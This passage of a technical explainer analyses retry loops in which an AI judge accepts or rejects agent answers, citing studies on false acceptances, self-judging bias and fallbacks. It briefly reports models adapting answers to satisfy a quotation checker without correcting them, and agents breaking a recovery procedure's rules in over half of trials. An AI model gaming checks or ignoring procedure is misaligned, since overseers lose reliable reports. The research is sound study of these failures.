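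False acceptances became more common as the number of attempts grew. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the same cause as in the thousand-question example. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the remaining tasks a passing program was more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models in the main comparison, even with no penalty for making more attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

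The rise differed greatly between models. It was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command families, whose best budget could be far larger when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues report finding no intuitive reason for this. For GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, extra attempts made little difference in any scenario, presumably because it solved most tasks early. These models are old, and the specific budgets shouldn't guide anyone today, but the results show that the same judge, on the same tasks, can produce a sharp decline with one model and a mild one with another.

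Retries can't raise a model's accuracy above a/s, the share of right programs among those that passed. For several of the weaker models, that share was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match GPT-4o.

Iyengar later reanalysed the same programs and found that the tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Wrong programs by strong models are evidently closer to correct ones. But strong models write far fewer wrong programs, so wrong ones still make up a smaller share of what passes. In the formula, stronger models have a higher f but a lower b relative to a.

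The quality of the judge matters at least as much as the number of attempts. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of much harder competition problems whose public tests rarely accept a wrong program. A computing budget 64 times as large raised the share of problems solved from 2.9% to 15.3%, with no sign of a downturn. A general bound in the same paper explains why. Compared with a judge that never accepts a wrong answer, an imperfect judge lowers the share of right answers by at most its average false-acceptance rate multiplied by the number of attempts. At a rate of 0.1%, ten attempts lower the share by at most one percentage point. The judges on MATH-500 had a rate of 50%, so the bound reaches 100 percentage points at two attempts and is useless beyond that.

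### The prediction tested on mathematics

Rao and colleagues measured the decline directly by sorting problems into three groups according to how many attempts they needed before a solution passed. They had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem and used a program to compare each final answer with the reference answer. In the first group, exactly one of the first two solutions passed. In the second, the first two failed and at least one of the next two passed. In the third, the first four failed and at least one of the next four passed.

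Three mathematicians with doctorates checked 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models checked 1,000 from each.

| Wrong among accepted solutions, according to | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

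All three rows rise, as expected from the arithmetic. With 100 solutions per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be chance. The language models' rejection rates followed the same trend but were much lower. In the last group, the experts rejected about half of the accepted solutions, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rejected one in eight. A developer who used that model to measure false acceptances would conclude that late answers are fairly reliable.

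The program in this experiment had the reference answers, and every solution it accepted ended with a matching final answer. The solutions that experts rejected as wrong must therefore mostly have reached the right result through faulty reasoning. In one of the published examples, from a different model, the solution degenerates into strings of unrelated words before stating the expected number. Whether such a solution counts as an error depends on its use. It would serve someone who only wanted the number, but Rao and colleagues study training data, where bad reasoning does harm even if the result is right.

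The groups also leave out the easiest problems, where the first two solutions both passed. Accepted solutions to these problems are probably sound more often, so the 28% overstates the error rate among all first and second attempts, and including them would make the rise steeper. Only one person read each solution, so the rate of disagreement between readers is unknown.

### From code and mathematics to documents

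The mechanism should carry over to questions about a company's documents. It requires a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers, and questions that differ in how quickly they get settled and how reliable the accepted answers are. Stroebl and colleagues likewise say that their ceiling doesn't depend on the subject matter. The effects may differ in size, though, and there are reasons to expect both larger and smaller ones.

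Every programming task and mathematics problem in these experiments had a solution, so the decline came only from differences in difficulty. With a document collection, some questions also have a = 0. These stay in the loop longer than most and can add only wrong answers. In the thousand-question example, they are 10% of the set but account for 34% of the wrong answers after twenty attempts. However, an agent searching documents can respond "not found", which a model writing a program seldom does. If the agent does so reliably when a = 0, b is close to zero for those questions and the budget hardly matters.

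The judges are different too. A unit test runs the program, and the mathematics checker in the study by Rao and colleagues had the answer key. A judge of answers drawn from documents usually has neither a test to run nor an answer key. The closest measurement here comes from MATH-500, where a typical language-model judge accepted 51% of wrong mathematics solutions, although checking a name against a passage may well be easier than checking a proof.

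Repeated attempts to answer a question from documents probably resemble one another more than repeated attempts to write a program do. Stroebl and colleagues set their models to produce varied programs, whereas an agent that searches the same index with similar words gets the same passages back. If the collection contains only an outdated version of a document, every attempt will find that version. These wrong answers appear early, and allowing more attempts neither adds to them nor fixes them.

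Many document questions also ask for lists, which can be partly right. Extra attempts can replace a short, correct list with a longer one that contains errors, or the reverse, and the three shares don't capture either change.

A better agent's late answers won't necessarily be more reliable. Suppose an improved model turned 200 of the 300 hard questions in the example into easy ones but didn't change the unanswerable ones. The fifth attempt would then answer 18 questions instead of 34, which is good. But only 34% of those answers would be right, down from 41%, because an even larger share of the questions still open would have no answer to find.

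## Which wrong answers get past the judge?

A wrong answer reaches the user only if the agent produces it and the judge accepts it. Which answers the judge accepts depends on what it checks. A presence check tests whether the response contains an answer, a support check tests whether the evidence backs the answer, and a correctness check tests whether the answer is right. The table shows how each check, if it worked perfectly, would judge three responses to the Lantern question about who reviewed a requirements document.

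| Response | Presence check | Support check | Correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I found no reviewers", and there were none | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Two ID numbers that appear nowhere in the records | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Two ID numbers from an outdated list of reviewers | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

A language model judging an answer without an answer key or a test to run has to rely on the evidence or on what it learned in training. For most document questions, the best available check is therefore whether the evidence supports the answer.

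### When "I don't know" counts as a failure

The judge in the Salesforce experiment does little more than check whether a response contains an answer. Such a check counts "I don't know" as a failed attempt, so if the question is unanswerable, only an invented answer can end the loop before the retry limit.

If the judge accepted honest abstentions, far fewer unanswerable questions would end in an invented answer. In the thousand-question example, each attempt at one of the 100 unanswerable questions has a 15% chance of producing an invented answer that the judge accepts. As a result, 56 of these questions end in an invented answer with five attempts, and 96 with twenty. Suppose the judge also accepted a "not found" response on half of all attempts at these questions. Invented answers would then make up 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50), or 23%, of the accepted responses. With either five or twenty attempts,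 23 of the 100 questions would end in an invented answer, because almost every question would have an accepted response by the fifth attempt.

A judge can't accept every "not found", though, because agents also give up on questions they could answer, and some of those are worth another attempt. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measures how often models abstain despite having sufficient information. The rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, both older models.

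The judge can tell the two cases apart only if it is given what the agent found. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they weren't enough to determine the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

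### A program that checks quotations

Nandula's study of company filings tests a support check inside a retry loop. A program checks the format, the page and the quotation, and a response that fails gets one retry with a message naming the failed check. The study uses 1,000 questions about 90 annual and quarterly reports from 45 large US companies. Each question comes with three pages. The requested figure is on one of them for 875 questions and absent for the other 125. The ten ranked models are small (7 to 21 billion parameters).

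The retry raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for eight of the ten models. With the retry, no model gave fewer wrong answers that passed every check, and four gave significantly more: Ministral-3-8B, Phi-4, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table covers the answerable questions, and its percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Wrong among passing answers, before retry | Right answers added | Wrong answers added | Wrong among additions |
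|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 9% | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 12% | 25 | 9 | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15% | 26 | 6 | 19% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 15% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 34 | 22 | 39% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18% | 26 | 17 | 40% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 22% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 23% | 31 | 16 | 34% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All ten | 15% | 204 | 79 | 28% |

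Before the retry, 5,293 right answers and 944 wrong ones passed the judge. The retry added 204 right and 79 wrong, so the added answers were wrong nearly twice as often as those that passed the first time. Answers accepted later were also worse in the mathematics experiment by Rao and colleagues. But some models gained right answers with few or no wrong ones. Qwen3.5-9B added 15 right and none wrong, and GLM-4.6V-Flash added 19 right and one wrong.

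Harder questions probably explain part of the difference, but the retry method may also contribute. Nandula ran the models at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from their choice of words. A plain rerun would have produced much the same response, so any change came mainly from the retry message. The message identified the failed check but gave the model no new information about the company. A model can respond by keeping its wrong figure and finding a line that contains it. Nandula warns that a retried answer may have been "adapted to the checker rather than corrected".

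The study counts a correct figure with a faulty quotation as a failure, so the model may already have had the right figure for some of the 204 additions. The published results also don't show whether retrying produced more invented figures, because they give abstentions on the 125 unanswerable questions only for the setup without retries.

### Why a genuine quotation isn't enough

Of the 944 wrong answers that passed before any retry, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale or in the wrong unit, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30% took a figure from the right line but the wrong column or period, like the Bank of America answer described earlier. The remaining 13% reported a different item. The program can't detect the first two kinds of error, because the quotation is real and contains the reported digits.

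These categories come from fixed rules, and a planned manual review never took place. In 30 of the answerable questions, the page with the answer doesn't state the unit. Leaving out these questions reduces the share of scale and unit errors only slightly, to 54%. Nandula suggests that a stronger program could also require the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units, and then check how they relate to the figure.

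Letting the models reason before answering worked much better than retrying. Five of the ten ranked models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working first. (For gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons, the comparison is between low and high effort.) Across these five, the results on the answerable questions were:

| Setup | Right answers | Wrong answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3,006 | 427 |
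| Plain, with one retry | 3,093 | 442 |
| Reasoning mode | 3,266 | 243 |

With reasoning, fewer wrong answers passed the judge for all five models, and the drop was significant for four. This is probably because a model can compare columns and look for units as it reasons, whereas the retry message contains nothing about either. However, reasoning required 8 to 67 times as much generated text per answer.

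Reasoning also lowered the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 82.7% to 74.6%. With reasoning, the model hit the length limit on 180 questions and gave no readable answer to 88 of them. On the answerable questions it finished within the limit, it was about as accurate as without reasoning.

### How often language models accept wrong answers

A language-model judge can in principle detect a wrong unit or a misread question because it evaluates meaning, but how often it does so varies greatly. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* tests agents that answer questions about UniProt, a database of proteins, by writing database queries. The judge was the agent's own model, given the question, the query, the results and the answer. It flagged 40.3% of the wrong answers and 16.2% of the right ones, so about six in ten wrong answers got through.

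The same study tested judges on errors planted in correct queries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 98.7% of these. Yet when Sonnet judged its own answers to questions written by people, it caught only 53.2% of the wrong ones on UniProt and 29.6% on Rhea, a database of chemical reactions. Most planted errors made the query return nothing, which is easy to notice, while nearly all of the agents' real mistakes on the main questions returned plausible results.

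Testing a judge on planted errors may therefore make it look much better than it is, so a valid test has to use the agent's own wrong answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) also argues, in theoretical terms, that the errors that matter are the ones a particular agent tends to make and its judge tends to miss.

Other studies give a similarly wide range. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges used in training, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions on MATH-500, while a specialised scoring model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of right answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check whether an agent had completed a task. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

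| Judge and material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own model, UniProt questions (*What Does an Ontology Catch?*) | 59.7% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, planted errors (same study) | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| Language model, MATH-500 (*Checking the Checkers*) | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Scoring model AceMath-7B-RM, altered solutions (same review) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Programs written by 19 models (*VerifierBench*) | 3.7–20.8% | 29.8–78.9% |

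No single figure from this table can be used as the rate for a judge of document questions, because the rates depend on the material, the kinds of error and where the developer sets the threshold. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges to reward small models for answering factual questions or abstaining. At its default threshold, one judge accepted 70–80% of the answers, many of them wrong. Raising the threshold made the judge stricter but had a drawback, discussed below.

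A correct verdict also has no effect if the system ignores it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the automatic gate passed all 220. The gate responded only to crashes and a few hard-coded tests, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. The judge's form also had no category for problems such as a wrong shopping cart, so the judge recorded most of them under "brand voice".

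### What the judge gets to see

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes outcome verification, which checks only the final answer, from process verification, which checks the steps that led to it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares the two on a simulated customer-support desk. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized model from 2024.

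When the judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the corresponding correct run. A judge that saw only the request and reply could not tell these runs apart, but the judge that checked the steps caught all 200 faulty ones.

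However, the step-by-step judge did badly on the fault that most resembles a hallucinated answer, so the case for showing the judge everything isn't decisive. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge caught nine of these, eight of them with the same wording. In one case it found that the steps followed the procedure and passed the run, even though none of them mentioned a subscription. A judge that checks how the agent searched still needs to compare the answer with what the search found.

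The advantage may also be smaller with real mistakes. Mohammadi let the same model run the support desk itself and used fixed rules to identify 13 faulty runs out of 60. The step-by-step judge flagged six of the 13, while the reply-only judge flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with four for the step-by-step judge.

For question answering, showing the judge the source passages matters most. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a collection of claims paired with source documents. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty claims it caught and the share of sound claims it accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

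The judge doesn't need to read everything the agent retrieved. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the text, yet the judge found 98% as many errors with these as with the full source. It raised slightly more false alarms. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms, and it still found almost as many errors.

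### When the judge resembles the agent

Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, as both agent and judge. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Each model judged answers from itself, from other models in its family, and from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family than weaker models did, but slightly fewer from other families.

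The same study tested a retry loop on 144 pairings of agent and judge. The agent kept answering until the judge accepted an answer or ten attempts ran out. If the judge rejected all ten, the system returned the last answer. Lu and colleagues predicted the change in accuracy by subtracting the agent's single-attempt accuracy from the share of accepted answers that are right (a/s in the earlier notation). The prediction fitted the results better with ten attempts than with three, as it should, because it assumes unlimited retries.

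By this measure, strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. One explanation the researchers offer is that these models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions but in 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Judging helped less with factual recall than with mathematics, presumably because checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

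Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found a similar bias in six small models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. When they judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had produced each one, every model was more likely to accept its own. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' wrong answers, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

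A judge from another company is therefore better where one is available, but it won't be fully independent. Nine leading models give only about as much information as two independent judges would, according to a result cited in *Checking the Checkers*.

Iyengar's reanalysis of the programming tests showed that strong models' errors are harder to catch, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests why. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to spot, while stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

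### Does the evidence suffice?

A judge can check whether the agent has found enough information to answer the question, instead of examining the answer. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes such a check in a Google product. After a search, a model reads the question, the retrieved passages and a draft answer, and lists what is missing. Another model turns that list into new searches, and the cycle repeats until the check passes.

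In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medication and the diet. The check finds nothing about allergies and suggests searching for "rashes", and that search finds the missing note. On 824 questions that require several facts, the system answered 90.1% correctly, even with three unrelated document collections mixed in.

This is far more useful than just telling the agent to try again, because the agent learns what to look for. But if the patient had no allergic reaction and the notes never mention the subject, the check would keep reporting missing information that no search can find. Rashtchian and Juan present the system's persistence as its main advantage and give no results for unanswerable questions, so it's unclear how well the system stops in such cases.

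Models are also unreliable at deciding when to answer and when to abstain. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarises a finding by Joren and colleagues that large models tend to answer when the retrieved text is insufficient, while small ones abstain or make mistakes even when it is sufficient. This is a reason to decide whether the evidence is sufficient in a separate step instead of leaving that to the model that writes the answer.

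Misleading evidence is harder to handle than missing evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models with five passages per question. In the misleading condition, the researcher replaced the right answer in a relevant passage with a plausible wrong one and placed that passage among four that contained no answer. Instructions to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. A sufficiency check would probably have the same trouble, since the altered passage appears to answer the question completely.

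### Right answers that the judge rejects

A stricter judge can do harm by flagging more right answers, which agents may then spoil when they retry. In the UniProt experiment, most of the answers the judge flagged were right, because the agents were right about 85% of the time. The published rates imply that it flagged roughly 210 wrong answers and 460 right ones. After one retry, agents had fixed 40 of the wrong answers and spoiled 83 of the right ones. Some of the 83 may have become abstentions, which the study counts as wrong, but the loop still ended with fewer right answers than it began with.

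A program in the same study checked the queries against a formal description of the database and flagged about as many right answers as the judge did. Retries after the program's flags fixed 28 wrong answers and made only five right ones wrong. The program told the agent which formal rule the query had broken. The judge instead gave a reason in ordinary language, which agents may have found harder to reject when it was plausible but mistaken.

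Kumar and colleagues found that feedback from a judge that lacks information can be worse than no feedback. When a model revised its responses using complaints from a judge that couldn't see the user's instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%. In a three-round test of the judge's feedback on a smaller sample, the share fell further with each round. Hiding the task from the judge is an extreme case. On factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the source text, its feedback lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and simply asking the model to revise lowered it almost as much.

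When each attempt starts from scratch, a false rejection discards a right answer, and the next attempt has to find it again. This mostly adds time if the rejections are random, but if the judge always rejects a certain kind of right answer, more attempts won't help. When Yue and Vance made their judges strict, the judges rejected some kinds of right answers more often than others. They accepted 54–92% of right answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13–45% of those about former states such as Yugoslavia.

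When one of four judges, each from a different company, rejected a right answer, at least two of the others usually did too, so a majority vote didn't solve the problem. If a question's right answer never passes, a retry loop can only end in a wrong answer or no answer, just as it would for an unanswerable question.

The thousand-question example shows how much a better judge helps and how quickly false rejections offset the benefit. The second judge in the table accepts half as many wrong answers per attempt as the original and just as many right ones. The third accepts as few wrong answers per attempt as the second, but also rejects a third of the right answers that the original accepts.

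| Judge | Attempts | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 660 | 196 | 143 |
| Half the false acceptances | 5 | 690 | 109 | 202 |
| Half the false acceptances, more false rejections | 5 | 629 | 121 | 249 |
| Half the false acceptances, more false rejections | 10 | 691 | 176 | 133 |

Halving the false acceptances cuts wrong answers by almost half and adds 30 right ones, because accepting a wrong answer ends the loop before the agent can find the right one. With the extra false rejections, the number of right answers falls below its original level. Allowing ten attempts brings it back to 691, but there are then 176 wrong answers, and most of the improvement over the original judge is gone.

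## What should happen when the attempts run out?

A stricter judge accepts fewer wrong answers but leaves more questions without an accepted answer. The fallback determines what the user gets for those questions.

### The questions that are left

In the thousand-question example, 10% of the questions are unanswerable. They make up 18% of the questions that remain after one attempt, 31% after five and 53% after twenty, so any fallback receives a larger share of unanswerable questions than the agent did.

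If a simple system answered all 143 questions left after five attempts and got a fifth of the answerable ones right, it would add about 20 right answers and 123 wrong ones. Of the 143 questions, 44 are unanswerable, so any system that never abstained would give at least 44 wrong answers. The table compares the simple system with a fallback that always abstains.

| Attempt budget | Questions left | Right / wrong if the fallback abstains | Right / wrong if it always answers |
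|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 450 / 75 | 528 / 472 |
| 5 | 143 | 660 / 196 | 680 / 320 |
| 20 | 7 | 708 / 284 | 709 / 291 |

The first row probably underrates the simple system, because 150 of the questions left at that point are easy. Still, the table shows the same reversal as with a system that must return its last answer. More attempts lead to more wrong answers if the fallback abstains and fewer if it always answers.

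*D-Mem* (You, Yuan and Cai, 2026) measured the effect of the mix using questions about long conversations. Its system first searches a compressed memory of the conversation. If a judge finds the answer irrelevant, unfaithful or incomplete, a slower method reads the whole conversation in chunks. On RealTalk, a set of 728 questions about real chats, GPT-4o-mini passed 24.7% of the questions to the slower method, which got 49.4% of them right, compared with 62.8% when it handled every question. On LoCoMo, a similar set, the slower method got 70.6% of the questions passed to it right, compared with 78.4% when it handled every question.

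The fallback was still worth having because it raised overall accuracy on RealTalk from 59.1% to 62.5%, or by about 14 points on the questions it received. Each of those questions, though, used about twelve times as much text as the others. You and colleagues also left out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which are meant to test whether a system notices that a question has no answer, so their gains are little evidence of how the fallback handles unanswerable questions.

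### A simpler system

When the Salesforce system falls back on its hybrid retriever, the judge doesn't check the answer, at least in the procedure that Choubey and colleagues describe.

The hybrid retriever does sometimes decline to answer. Tested alone on the whole set, it recognised 25.32% of the unanswerable questions, or 177 of 699. Other simple systems abstained far more often with the same language model. HippoRAG 2, which retrieves passages through a graph of the facts in them, recognised 52.07% and averaged 17.21 on the answerable questions, against 20.61 for the hybrid retriever. GraphRAG, another graph-based system, recognised 63.41% but averaged only 10.31. On these figures, many developers would accept HippoRAG 2's 3.4-point lower average because it correctly declines 187 more questions. However, nobody has tested it on only the questions that the agent leaves unanswered, which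 are the ones that matter here.

### Where did the surviving abstentions come from?

The retriever's 25.32% is close to the full system's 23.03% with one attempt. That may be a coincidence, or most of the abstentions may have come from the retriever.

If the judge rejected every "not found", all the correct abstentions came from the retriever, and extra attempts reduced them by giving the agent more chances to invent an answer before the question reached the retriever. If the retriever also abstained on a quarter of the unanswerable questions it received, as it did on the full set, then about 636 of the 699 unanswerable questions reached it after one attempt and about 529 after twenty. It would also have written about 475 of the 538 invented answers in the single-attempt condition. In that case, replacing this fallback with a plain "not found" would have prevented most of the invented answers.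 But the 25% rate is a guess, and the retriever may well abstain more often on questions the agent had already failed to answer.

Alternatively, the judge may have accepted some abstentions as valid. The paper's wording allows both readings. In one passage, the judge decides whether the agent produced a valid answer, which suggests that "not found" fails. Another passage describes the judge as a quality check for unsatisfactory responses, which a well-supported "not found" could pass.

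The results for other models give some support to the second reading, but only if GPT-4o wrote the fallback's answers for every agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agent recognised 445 unanswerable questions. If GPT-4o wrote the fallback's answers, the fallback could hardly have supplied many more than 177 of those, so the judge must have accepted the rest. The paper doesn't specify which model wrote them, and if each model wrote its own, the results don't favour either reading.

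The published data don't show which of the two readings is correct, but they do imply that the retriever supplied at least 27 of the original 161, and possibly all of them. An abstention that the judge accepts on the first attempt stays accepted under a larger budget, so the number accepted inside the loop can't fall as the budget grows, apart from chance differences between runs. The drop from 161 to 134 must therefore have happened in the fallback.

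Counting how many correct abstentions came from the fallback retriever at each budget would settle the matter. Also counting the unanswerable questions that reached the retriever would show how many invented answers came from the agent and how many from the retriever.

### The agent's best rejected answer

Instead of calling another system, the loop can return an answer that the judge rejected. Whether this is sensible depends on how often rejected answers are right. In the one-question example, each attempt has a 4% chance of producing a right answer that is rejected and a 40% chance of producing a wrong answer that is rejected, so about one rejected answer in eleven is right. In the UniProt experiment, roughly two thirds of the answers that the judge flagged were right, so discarding them all would have been a serious loss.

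Iyengar measured such a loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that an agent must repair. With a single attempt and no judge, the agent repaired 32.5% of them. When the system discarded every repair that a language-model judge scored below 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%. Returning the discarded repairs would recover those 7.4 percentage points, but it would also let through every wrong repair that the judge had rejected.

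If the judge gives scores, the system can return the highest-scoring answer rather than the last. In another of Iyengar's tests, doing this gave correct answers to 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when choosing among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA's science questions, it gave correct answers to about 43%, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge's verdict. These tests selected from all the answers, and a fallback limited to rejected answers would presumably do worse.

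Many answers can be left over when the attempts run out. In Nandula's company-filings study, Phi-4 retried 177 answers, and only 47 of them became the additional right and wrong answers already described. Some of the other 130 may contain the right figure with a faulty quotation, but the program can't identify which ones.

A system can also show the user its rejected candidates without choosing one. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts presenting several candidates and asking the user to pick as a proper abstention, but not silently choosing one. In the Lantern example, the agent could report that Tom Okafor suggested changes in a chat thread and that Mei Lin commented in a meeting on what may be a different document. The employee might know at once which one was right.

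### The model's memory

A language model can answer from what it learned in training, which works for famous subjects. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model answered 83.7% of questions about well-known people and organisations correctly from memory, about six percentage points more than with retrieved passages. For example, it answered from memory that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with retrieval it replied "Not enough information" when the search missed that fact. The two conditions used different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact.

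Instructions strongly affect whether a model answers from memory. When the same model received three true but irrelevant passages and instructions to answer only from them, it abstained on all 147 runs, although it could often have answered correctly from memory. A developer who wants memory as a fallback therefore has to ask for it in a separate step with different instructions.

Newer models can answer more questions from memory. *Glasseek* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 without web access on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. It could answer up to 28%, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open models. Memory is nearly useless for questions about a company's private records, as GPT-4o's results without the Salesforce records showed, so falling back on it there would be almost the same as abstaining.

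Even when an answer from memory is right, the user can't check it against the sources. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls such an answer "correct but unsupported". An example is naming Shakespeare as the author of *Romeo and Juliet* when the document mentions only *Hamlet*. Few users would object to that, but if the task is to report what the documents contain, a grader should count such an answer as hallucinated even when it is true.

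### A stronger model

Passing the hard questions to a better model helps, but less than that model's usual accuracy would suggest. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a coding agent that sometimes recommends software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because attackers can register the invented names. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had two attempts at each of 300 requests. A program checked the package names, and if both attempts failed, the larger Llama-3.3-70B took over under the same check.

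| Stage | Requests handled | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 300 | 186 (62%) |
| Second attempt | 114 | 28 (25%) |
| Larger model | 85 | 14 (16%) |

A technical fault lost one request before the larger model could try it. The remaining 72 requests ended with a warning not to install the packages, so the system in effect abstains when the larger model also fails.

Raj and Sahu point out that about 84% of the small model's failures recurred with the larger one, and they recommend a fallback from a different model family. That is reasonable advice, but their experiment didn't test one, and the mix of requests could explain much of the recurrence. The small model never exhausted its attempts on routine data-engineering requests, but it did on 22 of the 30 requests in the most adversarial group. That group made up 10% of all requests but about a quarter of those that went to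 the larger model.

Recovery can be even rarer with newer models. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 12 command-line tasks that an agent had already failed partway through and had three GPT-5.6 models retry, verify the current result or replace the agent. They tried each option once per task, chose the best one for that task and measured its success in fresh trials. It succeeded 1.4% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna, 4.5% for Terra and 8.3% for Sol. These figures probably understate what the models can do, because the models broke the recovery procedure's rules in more than half of the 864 trials. Some tasks are also beyond every available system. Of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted agents had repaired.

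*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) points out that passing a question to the next model adds a right answer only if the first model was wrong and the next one is right, and loses one if the first was right and the next is wrong. After several rejections, such losses should be uncommon if the judge is good and fairly common if it rejects many right answers. The stronger model also can't correct wrong answers that pass the check, because it never receives them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) notes that these answers go out unflagged. In the thousand-question example, there are 196 of them after five attempts, more than the 143 questions that reach the fallback.

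The stronger stage can be the same model with its thinking mode on. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) includes a schedule for coding tasks in which a model makes four tries and then, if its programs keep failing the tests, up to four more in that mode. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead sends the questions that cautious models decline to models that decline less often. This raises coverage, but the least cautious model ends up with the hardest questions.

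### A person

A person can look in places the agent can't reach, ask a colleague, or notice that the question is based on a mistake, but this takes time. In the thousand-question example, a system that hands over every unresolved question sends people 475 questions after one attempt, 143 after five and 7 after twenty. Raising the limit from five attempts to twenty therefore sends people 136 fewer questions, but the agent answers 48 of those correctly and 88 wrongly, and no person checks the answers.

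People also spend effort on questions with no answer, which make up almost a third of the 143. It helps if the agent tells them what it has already searched.

The handover to a person should be built into the system, because models differ in whether they use it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models on a simulated customer-service task in which the agent's notes had lost a detail needed to exchange the right item. When the agent had a tool for transferring the customer to a person, the leading models used it, while GPT-4o-mini and the open models, including one with 70 billion parameters, made the wrong exchange. Without the tool, most models, including the leading ones, made the wrong exchange. In a retry loop, the program that counts the attempts can make the transfer itself, so the handover need not depend on the model's judgement.

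Sometimes the easiest option is to ask the user, since one reply may supply information that no number of further attempts would find. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests agents that receive a vague request with two weak clues, while the user holds between 2 and 20 further details. Each question to the user counts toward a fixed limit, because the user's attention is treated as limited too.

### An abstention that says what was searched

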